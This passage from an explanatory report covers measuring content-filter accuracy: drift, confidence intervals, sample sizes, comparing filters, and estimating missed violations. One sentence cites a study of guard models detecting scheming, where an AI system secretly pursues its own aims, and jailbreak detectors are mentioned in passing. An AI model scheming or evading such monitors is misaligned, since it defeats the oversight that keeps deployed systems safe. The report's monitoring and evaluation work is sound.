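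Guard models, which are language models that classify prompts and replies for safety, show similar results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that every guard model tested scored at least 6.5 percentage points lower on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The new prompts also disguised their purpose more, which may explain part of the drop.

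Classifiers do not always lose much accuracy on data from a new source. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model, Ministral, to find toxic discussions on the software-development site GitHub. The researchers tested it on another group's dataset, which covered 2012 to 2018 and used a different method to select conversations. Ministral classified 297 of 314 conversations correctly, or 95%. A filter that never flagged anything would have classified 77% correctly.

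The main early evidence from a company's own traffic comes from OpenAI's paper on its moderation system, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI trained classifiers on three sets of data and tested each classifier on a sample of production traffic. The first set had about 90,000 public examples. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third added a further 60,000 labelled examples from production. The table shows each classifier's area under the precision-recall curve.

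| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |

All three classifiers were tested on the same data, so prevalence cannot explain the differences between columns. The amount of training data is a poor explanation too, because the synthetic examples outnumbered the production ones and usually helped much less. Markov and colleagues point out that production prompts were usually much longer than public examples and often contained sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. Public datasets also used different definitions of harm. Perspective did better than OpenAI's classifier on the Jigsaw data, while OpenAI's did better on data labelled under its own categories. *HateDay* later found a similar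 gap between research data and real content across many more languages.

### Shifts built by the experimenter

The largest drop comes from an artificial shift. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* describes simple classifiers applied to language-model embeddings of 10,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic. When the researchers added random noise to the embeddings, ROC-AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. The classifiers were often confident when wrong because the noise moved many embeddings across the decision boundary without bringing them closer to it on average.

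The researchers say that noise of size 0.02 was enough to cause this, and that it turns an embedding by about one degree. One degree is too low for the random noise in the paper's main formula, which adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, and the embedding has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by about 31 degrees. A large disturbance could plausibly break a classifier, but the experiment does not show that a tiny one would. Random noise is also a poor imitation of a model update, which would probably move similar texts in similar directions. The researchers acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that they do not know how far embeddings move in practice.

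In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o changed 9.4% of its verdicts and Perspective 2.9%. Replacing the same words with familiar synonyms might also have changed some verdicts, so the newness of the words may not be the cause. Some models never changed a verdict because they gave every sentence the same label, so their consistency isn't evidence of robustness.

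Sandoval and Topcu instead changed the mix of traffic, adding one category of harm at a time to a stream of prompts and replies filtered by Llama-Guard-3, a guard model from Meta. Across ten categories, the share of harmful items it missed ranged from 10.5% to 40.9%. The categories were new to the researchers' monitoring system but not necessarily to Llama-Guard-3, so the range shows how unevenly an unchanged classifier can perform across kinds of content. Leong's simulated shifts give no comparable figure because, as Leong explains, they tested whether a monitor detected changed scores and did not measure lost accuracy.

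### What distinguishes the classifiers that held up

Elapsed time poorly predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses. The GitHub system did well on conversations up to fourteen years old, while the jailbreak detector got noticeably worse within nine months. The classifiers that stayed accurate were still working on the same platform, or at least on the same kind of discussion. In the Civil Comments test, the labels also came from the same annotation project.

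Classifiers also seem to lose more accuracy when people are trying to get past them. Jailbreak writers had to find new methods as AI companies trained their models to resist the old ones, and DynaHate's contributors set out to cause mistakes. Most people arguing under a news article or about a piece of software have less reason to disguise what they write. This explanation fits the results, but it is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways.

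Classifiers do worse on indirect language even without a time gap between training and test data. Bokaei and colleagues found that their all-years models had an average F1 of 84 on openly hateful tweets but below 7 on tweets that expressed hate through allusion or sarcasm. In one example, the writer asked a group of clerics what colour of rope they would prefer, which Persian readers would recognise as a call to hang them. These indirect tweets made up 7% of the hateful tweets but about 31% of the hateful tweets that the Llama 3 model missed. If a community switched from slurs to allusions, newer training data might not be enough to restore recall.

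Broader training data sometimes helps. Training on all ten years improved results on the older Persian tweets, and production data greatly improved OpenAI's classifier. But *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that training guard models on more varied safety data did not reliably improve their performance on unfamiliar failures. It consistently helped with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, but some other results did not improve or got worse. Data that resembles the traffic a filter will receive may therefore be more useful than data that is only more varied.

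### From months to days

None of these studies measured how a deployed filter's accuracy changed from day to day. Piet and colleagues say that testing on AI companies' user traffic would be most accurate, but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible. Companies can test on their own traffic, and a few have published results. *HateDay* used real posts, but only from one day, and Tonneau and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other periods.

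*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) had the most frequent regular tests of these studies, but its classifier predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, rather than violations. The classifier's ROC-AUC declined gradually over 52 weekly tests when the researchers trained it only once, and stayed steadier when they retrained it every quarter. Engagement may change for different reasons than abuse does, so a content filter may decline at a different rate.

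Tests months apart are better at measuring a trend than daily variation. The jailbreak detector's recall may have fallen unevenly, even though its loss of 5.3 percentage points over nine months averages only about 0.02 points a day, far too little to notice from one day to the next. In the reconstructed stream, individual jailbreak templates became popular and grew to dominate the daily samples. If the detector missed one of these templates, recall could drop within days and recover when people moved on to another. An average over 28 days would hide much of these changes.

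Larger swings can also occur without any long-term trend. In the Reddit test, Perspective's F1 on hateful posts was 0.49 in 2017, 0.35 in 2018 and 0.47 in 2019. An evaluator with data from only two consecutive years would have reported a steep decline or a strong improvement, depending on which two. Some of the variation may be due to chance in which posts the dataset included.

Tests on constructed shifts measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose if a particular change happened, but not how often such changes happen. The filter's records don't reliably show how often they happen either, because they include only the violations it caught, so the kinds it misses most often will look rarer than they are.

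## Why do rare violations make two days, or two filters, hard to compare?

Part of any difference between two days' figures is chance, because reviewers label only a sample of the traffic and another sample from the same day would have given different figures. Chance moves measured recall by about one percentage point if the sample contains a few thousand violations, but can move it by twenty points if there are only twenty violations.

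### What a random sample contains

Suppose 1 in 10,000 items is a violation, and reviewers label 10,000 items drawn at random. On average they find one violation, but the chance that they find none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. They have the same chance of finding exactly one, an 18% chance of finding two and an 8% chance of finding more. If they repeat this the next day with prevalence unchanged, the two counts will differ about seven times in ten. Finding no violations on Monday and two on Tuesday therefore does not show that abuse has risen.

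Recall is even harder to measure, because only the violations count towards it. A sample with one violation gives a recall of either 0% or 100%. Reviewers would have to label about 200,000 random items to find twenty violations. Some sampling designs find more violations for the same number of labels, but a recall figure based on twenty violations is imprecise however they were found.

### Eighteen out of twenty, then fourteen

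Suppose a filter catches 18 of 20 known violations on Monday, a recall of 90%, and 14 of 20 on Tuesday, a recall of 70%. This looks like a serious decline. To judge it, the operator needs a confidence interval for each figure, which is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends the Wilson interval among others. If the filter catches x of n violations, the interval is

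(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Monday this gives 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70% to 97%. For Tuesday it gives 48% to 85%.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 77% to 103% for Monday's recall. If the filter had caught all 20, the interval would have zero width, as if recall were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals of this kind on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 data points, the nominal 95% intervals included the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well even on smaller samples.

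The two days' intervals overlap, but a direct test of the difference is better. Fisher's exact test measures how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The filter missed 8 of the 40 violations. If someone shuffled all 40 and dealt them into two piles of 20, the misses would split 2 and 6, or more unevenly, about 24% of the time, so p is about 0.24. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is too cautious on small samples, but the ordinary test for two proportions gives about 0.11, which isn't significant either. After 18 catches on Monday, Fisher's test would give a significant result only if the filter caught 11 or fewer on Tuesday.

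Recall may still have fallen. A 95% interval for the change, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from a fall of 43 percentage points to a rise of 5. With only twenty violations a day, we can't rule out a severe fall or confirm a small one.

### How many violations a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. To have 80% power at the 5% significance level, the ordinary test needs this many violations on each day:

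n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

p is the old recall, q is the new recall, and m is their average. The table starts from a recall of 90%, and the last column assumes that reviewers label items chosen at random.

| Recall falls from 90% to | Violations needed each day | Items to label each day, at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 690 | 6.9 million |
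| 80% | about 200 | 2 million |
| 70% | about 62 | 620,000 |
| 50% | about 20 | 200,000 |

At ten seconds an item, 2 million labels would take more than 5,500 hours of work for each day compared. Using Fisher's test would raise the number of violations needed from 200 to about 220. The twenty violations in the example were enough to detect a drop to 50%, but would miss most smaller drops.

Small test sets are also a problem where positives are common. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites a 2020 finding that standard-sized test sets in language processing are too small for many of the differences that papers report as significant. When positives are rare, far more texts have to be labelled. In one of Anglin's examples, a researcher needs 99 positives to get a 90% confidence interval no wider than five points either side of a recall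 of 90%. That requires labelling 396 texts if a quarter of them are positive, and 990,000 if only 1 in 10,000 is.

For precision, n in the Wilson formula is the number of flagged items reviewed. If 80 of 200 are violations, the interval is about 33% to 47%. An operator can often see a change in precision within a day, while an equal change in recall would take weeks to establish.

### Finding nothing

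When reviewers find no violations in n random items, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is above about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for drug trials that report no harmful effects. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, since the rule assumes they would have recognised any case that occurred.

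The limit can leave a filter's recall very uncertain. Suppose a filter catches 90 violations per million items, and reviewers find no violations in 10,000 items it passed. The rule allows for up to 3 missed violations per 10,000 items, or 300 per million. Recall could then be anywhere from 23% (90/390) to 100%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong the evidence from a clean test is, meaning one with no harmful replies. If an AI model's true rate of harmful replies is 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used public set, will come out clean 59% of the time. At half that rate, it will come out clean 77% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. The evidence is stronger when harmful replies are more common, since a clean result is about fourteen times likelier at a rate of 1 in 200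 than at 1 in 100. Kaur therefore defends such tests for common harms but argues that no test set of practical size can certify a model against the rarest ones.

### Twenty items from one account are not twenty pieces of evidence

Abuse often arrives in batches, but the calculations so far treat each item as independent. Suppose five of the six violations the filter missed on Tuesday were copies of one scam, sent from one account. If we count the copies once, the filter caught 14 of 16 distinct violations, or 88%, which is close to Monday's figure. All five copies reached users, so they belong in a count of Tuesday's harm, but they are only one piece of evidence about how the filter will do on Wednesday.

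Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each account contributes B items, it is approximately

1 + ρ(B − 1)

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, describes how alike the results are within an account. It is 0 if catching one of an account's items says nothing about the others, and 1 if the filter always catches all of them or none. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For example, 200 violations from 20 accounts, ten each, with ρ at 0.5, have a design effect of 5.5 and are worth about 36 independent violations. If the filter catches 180 of them, the naive interval for recall is 85% to 93%, and the corrected one is 76% to 96%. Anglin also recommends a further adjustment for the small number of authors, which widens it slightly more.

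Even a weak correlation matters when each account sends many items. With ρ at 0.1 and 30 items per account, the design effect is 3.9, so an operator needs almost four times as many items as it would if they were independent. Anglin suggests using the average for B when accounts differ in size, but on abuse traffic this can make the design effect far too small. Suppose one account sends 100 violations and another 100 accounts send one each. The average is about 2, which gives a design effect of 1.5 if ρ is 0.5. The correct calculation weights each account by its number of items, which raises B to 50.5 and the design effect to about 26, so the 200 violations provide only as much information as about eight independent ones.

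Resampling is another way to estimate the uncertainty. It redraws the sample many times and measures how much the result varies. Each redraw should select whole accounts, as *evalci* does with its groups of related items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in model behaviour, likewise resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. For a filter, the right group may be larger than an account, because one campaign can use hundreds of accounts. Grouping messages that are nearly identical or share a link catches some of these campaigns.

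### Checking many categories every day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on up to one day in twenty when nothing has changed. An operator who tested all thirteen of OpenAI's moderation categories every day would get at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.95^13, or 49%, of days, if the categories varied independently and each test had exactly a 5% error rate. Over 30 days, there would be about 20 false alarms across all categories. Fisher's test would give fewer, because its error rate is below 5% on small counts, but the operator would still investigate many false alarms. The category with the largest relative change is also likely to be one of the rarest, since small counts vary most in proportion to their size.

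The simplest correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each category must reach p below 0.0038. This keeps the chance of any false alarm that day below 5%, even if results in different categories are correlated. It also reduces power, so detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one category now takes about 350 violations a day instead of 200. Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, gives the same protection but loses less power because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The library's other option, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so it allows a few false alarms. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison it runs, including those the user might not report.

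### Running two filters on the same items

An operator can compare an old filter with a new one by running both on the same items, so neither is tested on easier traffic. This isn't possible when comparing Monday with Tuesday. The operator can also skip most of the labelling, because when both filters give an item the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, and the item doesn't change the difference in their error counts.

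Suppose the two filters process a million items and disagree on 300. The old filter alone flagged 150, and reviewers find 2 violations among them. The new filter alone flagged the other 150, and 12 of those are violations. McNemar's test uses only these 14 violations. If the filters were equally good at catching violations, each of the 14 would be equally likely to have been caught by either filter. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would then have a probability of 0.013, so the new filter's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The new filter also raised 138 false alarms that the old one did not, while the old one raised 148 that the new one did not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

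Reviewers needed 300 labels for this. If the filters had recalls of 80% and 90%, testing each on its own random sample containing 100 violations would have required about 2 million labels, and Fisher's test would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for approving model updates. In replayed tests, the procedure needed a median of 327 labels to reach a decision, compared with 2,906 when labelling randomly chosen items. It also keeps its stated error rate when the operator checks the results daily, whereas an ordinary test does not if the operator keeps checking and stops at the first significant result. Some updates need no labels at all, because two models that disagree on 0.02% of traffic cannot differ in accuracy by more than 0.02 percentage points.

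Approving an updated filter without labelling anything, because it rarely disagrees with the old one, is dangerous when violations are rare. Suppose the old filter flags 200 items per million and a faulty update flags nothing. The two disagree on only 0.02% of traffic, so an operator who tolerates a 0.1-percentage-point loss of accuracy would approve the faulty filter. To avoid this, the operator has to set the tolerance far below the prevalence of violations, or give a missed violation much more weight than a false alarm, which Balachandran's method allows.

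### What the disagreements leave out

The 300 labels show that the new filter caught ten more violations than the old one, but not whether it caught 90 instead of 80 or 20 instead of 10. Suppose reviewers then label the items that both filters flagged and find 78 violations. That brings the total to 80 for the old filter and 90 for the new one, so the new filter's recall is 1.125 times the old one's. Neither recall is known, because nobody has looked for the violations that both filters missed.

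| Violations missed by both filters | Old filter's recall | New filter's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 98% |
| 8 | 80% | 90% |
| 108 | 40% | 45% |
| 908 | 8% | 9% |

Medical screening has the same limitation. Trials usually give the definitive test only to people who screen positive, because it is often invasive and costly. In *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain that such trials can estimate the ratio of two tests' recalls but not either recall on its own. Some missed patients are diagnosed later, after they fall ill, much as users report some missed posts. But *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* points out that a case goes uncounted if both tests miss it and no diagnosis follows during the study, so observed recall can differ from true recall.

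Filters are likely to miss some of the same violations if their developers trained them on similar data. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators on 720 AI replies. Only the first was right on 39, only the second was right on 170, and both were wrong on 27. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 18. The excess was modest, and the evaluators did a different job from a content filter. But if two filters share more misses than chance would produce, the second catches fewer of the first one's misses than its overall recall would suggest.

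One way to get absolute figures is to assume that the old model performs as it did in an earlier test. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, did this for software that detects an irregular heartbeat. Experts labelled only the 307 recordings, out of 4,302, on which the old and new models disagreed. Using the old model's false-positive rate of 27.3% from the earlier test, Musgrove and colleagues estimated the new model's at 12.5%. On a second, fully labelled dataset, the new model's rate was similar, at 11.1%, but the old model's was 18.6%, so the improvement was only about half as large. The second dataset came from different patients, and the researchers warn that drift in the data can undermine the assumed figures. An operator who suspects that traffic has changed therefore has little basis for relying on last year's recall.

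Labelling only the items on which two filters disagree may not settle which has the higher F1. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, all flagged by the first and passed by the second, and one of those is positive. Of the other seven items, both classifiers flag three and pass four. If the three remaining positives are among the items both passed, the first classifier has the higher F1, 0.20 against 0. If they are the items both flagged, the second does, 0.86 against 0.80. The ranking therefore depends on the items where the classifiers agree, which nobody has labelled. An operator can avoid the problem by comparing violations caught and false alarms separately.

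### Why a ROC curve can flatter a filter

So far each filter has had a fixed threshold. A ROC curve shows how recall and the false-positive rate change together as the threshold moves. A good curve rises steeply near the left edge, where the false-positive rate is close to zero. When violations are rare, nearly all the differences that matter to reviewers lie in a thin strip along that edge. The table shows three possible results for a filter with 90% recall on a million items, at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

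| False-positive rate | Violations flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

On a ROC plot, all three points lie within the first hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a reader could hardly tell them apart. Yet one filter would send reviewers far more harmless items than violations, while nearly half of the items another sent would be violations. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, attribute the confusion to a natural misreading of specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. A specificity of 99% sounds excellent, but across a million harmless items it means 10,000 false positives. A precision-recall curve plots precision directly, which makes the difference between the filters obvious.

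McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more frequent. They reject the common belief that it is a better score for choosing between models than the area under the ROC curve. A platform that relied on it might improve a filter for the language where abuse is most frequent and neglect the others.

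Precision-recall curves are hard to compare across days because they shift whenever prevalence changes. ROC curves avoid this problem, but a change in the false-positive rate that doubles the reviewers' workload can be too small to see on them. If a day's sample contains twenty violations, recall on both curves changes in steps of five percentage points. It is usually more useful to report recall, precision and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, with an interval for each.

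### When to pool several days

An operator who finds twenty violations a day can pool the results from several days. A week gives 140 violations, enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about five points. Detecting a fall to 80% takes 200 violations, or ten days of results, so the operator would compare one ten-day period with another.

Pooling days is sound when the operator wants the average over the period and neither the filter nor the policy changed during it. The periods being compared should also contain the same mix of weekdays, so two weeks is a better length than ten days. If a campaign ran throughout, its messages count as one group, so seven days of it may provide little more information than one day.

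Pooling several days of labels is a poor choice when the suspected change is shorter than the pooled period. Suppose a filter catches 18 of 20 violations on each of six days and 11 of 20 on the seventh. The weekly total is 119 of 140, a recall of 85% with an interval of 78% to 90%, which looks only slightly disappointing. Comparing the bad day with the other six combined gives a p-value below 0.001, which is still convincing after correcting for the choice among seven days. The operator can make that comparison only if the labels are stored by day.

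A weekly average can also dilute a permanent change. If recall falls from 90% to 70% on a Friday and stays there, the Monday-to-Sunday average is still about 81%. When the operator knows the date of a possible cause, such as a model update or a new market, it is better to split the data at that date than at the end of the week. If the operator instead picks a date because the figures look worse afterward, the comparison needs the same correction as the seven days, because the operator has in effect tested every possible date.

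## How can an operator estimate what a filter misses?

Reviewing flagged items shows how many violations a filter caught, but recall also depends on how many it missed. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 items, and half of a labelled sample of the flagged items are violations. Precision is about 50%, and the filter caught about 1,000 violations. Its recall is about 99% if it missed 10 others and about 10% if it missed 9,000, and reviewing the flagged items can't show which is true.

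User reports of content that the filter let through provide some evidence of what it misses. But Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms and some users do not report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. In a private conversation with a chat system, the only person who could report a violation is often the one who asked for it. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) note in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that reports can also be false, since anyone can flag a post, possibly out of malice.

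Appeals come from people whose content the filter acted on, so they contain no information about misses. They are a biased sample even of false positives, because some people with a good case never appeal and some spammers always do. The number of reports or appeals can also jump because the platform moved the button for submitting them.

### Labelling a random sample of unflagged items

To estimate the misses, reviewers have to label some of the items the filter passed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the calculation for searches through large document collections, such as those in lawsuits:

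recall = C / (C + M)

An operator can estimate C, the number of violations the filter caught, by multiplying the number of flagged items by the share of violations in a random sample of them. The same calculation for unflagged items gives M, the number it missed. In the example, 998,000 items are unflagged. If reviewers label a random sample of 5,000 of these and find one violation, M is 998,000 × 1/5,000, or about 200. Recall is C/(C + M), which is about 1,000/1,200, or 83%.

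With only one violation as evidence, the exact 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from about 5 to about 1,100, so recall could be anywhere from 47% to over 99%. This range does not include the uncertainty about the 1,000 violations caught.

The estimate can be more misleading when reviewers find no violations. If the filter really missed 200 violations, a sample of 5,000 will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and the formula will then give 100% recall. With a sample of 1,000, this happens 82% of the time. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to label fewer items. The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but estimates from 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%.

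Wei and colleagues calculate how many randomly sampled items an operator must label to estimate the share of violations to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. The operator needs about 1,500 labels if 5.9% of items are violations, and about 96,000 if 0.1% are. For the example's violation rate of 1 in 5,000, the same formula gives about 480,000.

Rules of thumb from other fields can be far too lenient for estimating what a filter misses. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal document review on samples of 2,399, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents left behind to within two percentage points. In the example, a two-point error in the estimate for unflagged traffic would be about 20,000 items, ten times as many as the filter flagged.

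### Labelling more items where misses are likely

Unflagged items are not all equally suspicious. In stratified sampling, the operator divides them into groups, or strata, usually by score, and labels a larger share of the groups where violations are more likely. The estimated number of misses is

M = Σ Nₕ × vₕ / nₕ

where Nₕ is the number of items in group h, nₕ is the number that reviewers label, chosen at random within the group, and vₕ is the number of violations they find. The sum covers all the groups. Each violation found therefore counts Nₕ/nₕ times, which is one divided by its chance of selection. This inverse-probability weight corrects for the heavier sampling of some groups.

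The operator in the example could have used the same 5,000 labels like this:

| Unflagged items | Number | Labelled | Weight | Violations found | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 18 | 180 | About 110 to 280 |
| All the rest | 978,000 | 3,000 | 326 | 0 | 0 | 0 to nearly 1,000 |

Estimated recall is 1,000/1,180, or 85%, close to the earlier figure. The labels just below the threshold show that the filter missed at least 100 or so violations, so recall can't be much above 90%. But the lower end of the range has hardly changed, because the low-scoring group could still contain nearly 1,000 violations, which would put recall at only about 46%.

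The sheer number of low-scoring items limits how precisely the operator can estimate misses. A single violation among those 3,000 labels would have added 326 to the estimated misses and cut estimated recall from 85% to 66%. To show that the group contains at most 100 violations, reviewers would have to label about 29,000 items without finding any. The operator also can't assume that the group contains no violations. A low score means that an item doesn't resemble the violations the classifier learned to recognise, and a new kind of violation may not resemble them either.

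Putting nearly all the labels just below the threshold is therefore a mistake. The most efficient plan makes nₕ, the number of labels for each group, proportional to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the share of violations in the group. Even if the low-scoring group in the example contained only 20 violations, this rule would give it about 70% of the labels. The operator doesn't know pₕ in advance, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each group. They then add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that every group gets some labels even if its pilot contained no violations.

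In Wei and colleagues' simulation on news comments, the best choices saved up to half of the labels. In six Reddit communities, the savings ranged from 15% to 42%. The researchers also estimated the share of personal attacks that moderators had removed in each community, which ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These estimates are upper limits because the researchers could not see all the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack.

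Stratifying the sample by classifier score helps more when the low-scoring groups contain almost no positives. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), a classifier looked for paragraphs about wages, and very few of those scoring below 0.6 were about wages. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups, instead of a simple random sample, reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

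Pinterest uses a version without fixed groups. Dobi and colleagues make an item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. In their simulation, this made the confidence interval for prevalence about 46% narrower than when they sampled by views alone. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate, even though the sample contained many more violations.

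If changing traffic makes the score outdated, this method's estimate becomes less precise but not biased, provided every item has a known chance of selection above zero. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline in the score's ability to separate violations from harmless items, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

### Looking for misses with a second classifier

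An operator can also run a different classifier over the unflagged items and have people review whatever it flags. Each violation they confirm is one the filter missed. If they confirm 150 in the example, the filter's recall is at most 1,000/1,150, or 87%. It may be much lower, because the second classifier also misses violations.

The two classifiers may well miss the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Content moderation is a different task, but its classifiers may also share errors.

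The second classifier is more useful for dividing the unflagged items into groups. Reviewers can sample heavily from the items that the filter scored low and the second classifier scored high, and also label some of the items that both scored low. The second classifier's blind spots then make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they never caught. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is n₁ × n₂ / m. Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have checked a program. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not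 "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a variant, Chapman's estimate, which also works when the two catches have nothing in common:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Two filters can serve as the two catches. In the previous section's comparison, the old filter caught 80 violations and the new one caught 90, including 78 that the old one also caught. Both formulas estimate a total of about 92, which is the number of different violations the two filters found between them. If the method is right, the filters together missed no violations.

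The method assumes that a violation caught by one filter is no more likely to be caught by the other, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 500 threats in plain words and 500 in coded slang, and each of two filters catches 90% of the plain threats and 10% of the coded ones. Each filter catches 500 threats, and even if their errors are independent within each kind, both catch the same 410. The estimated total is then 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610, when there are actually 1,000 threats. Each filter's recall appears to be 82% when it is actually 50%.

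Other problems push the estimate up. If two filters specialise in different kinds of violation, they overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimated total is too high. False positives have the same effect if nobody checks the flagged items. An operator who doesn't know whether the upward or downward biases are larger can't treat the result as either an upper or a lower limit.

The independence assumption holds if the second catch is a random sample of all traffic. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) uses this design to count disease cases, with an accurate test for everyone in the random sample. An operator can likewise estimate a filter's recall as the share of violations in the random sample that the filter caught. This estimate is sound, but the sample has to be large enough to contain a useful number of violations, so the method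 no longer reduces the amount of labeling needed.

### Planting known violations

Operators can also plant known violations in the traffic and count how many the filter catches. The classifier scores a planted item as it would in an offline test, so planting mainly tests the software around the classifier, such as the part that splits long conversations or sends flagged items to reviewers. The result applies only to violations like the planted ones, so an operator who plants last year's scams learns nothing about scams that nobody has noticed yet.

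An operator can also use planted items to check human reviewers, who tend to overlook rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who label a random sample of unflagged items may see one violation in 5,000. Reading messages is a different task from searching images, but if reviewers missed rare violations in a similar way, the filter's recall would look better than it is.

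Airports in many countries monitor baggage screeners by projecting fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such items also help people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was.

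In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the additional displays contained it. Planted items may therefore help reviewers find similar violations without helping much with others, and reviewers' scores on planted items would then overstate how well they find other violations. A simple alternative is to mix flagged and unflagged items in one queue, which makes violations less rare. The violations are also real and recent, and reviewers can't tell which items the filter flagged.

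### Comparing groups of conversations

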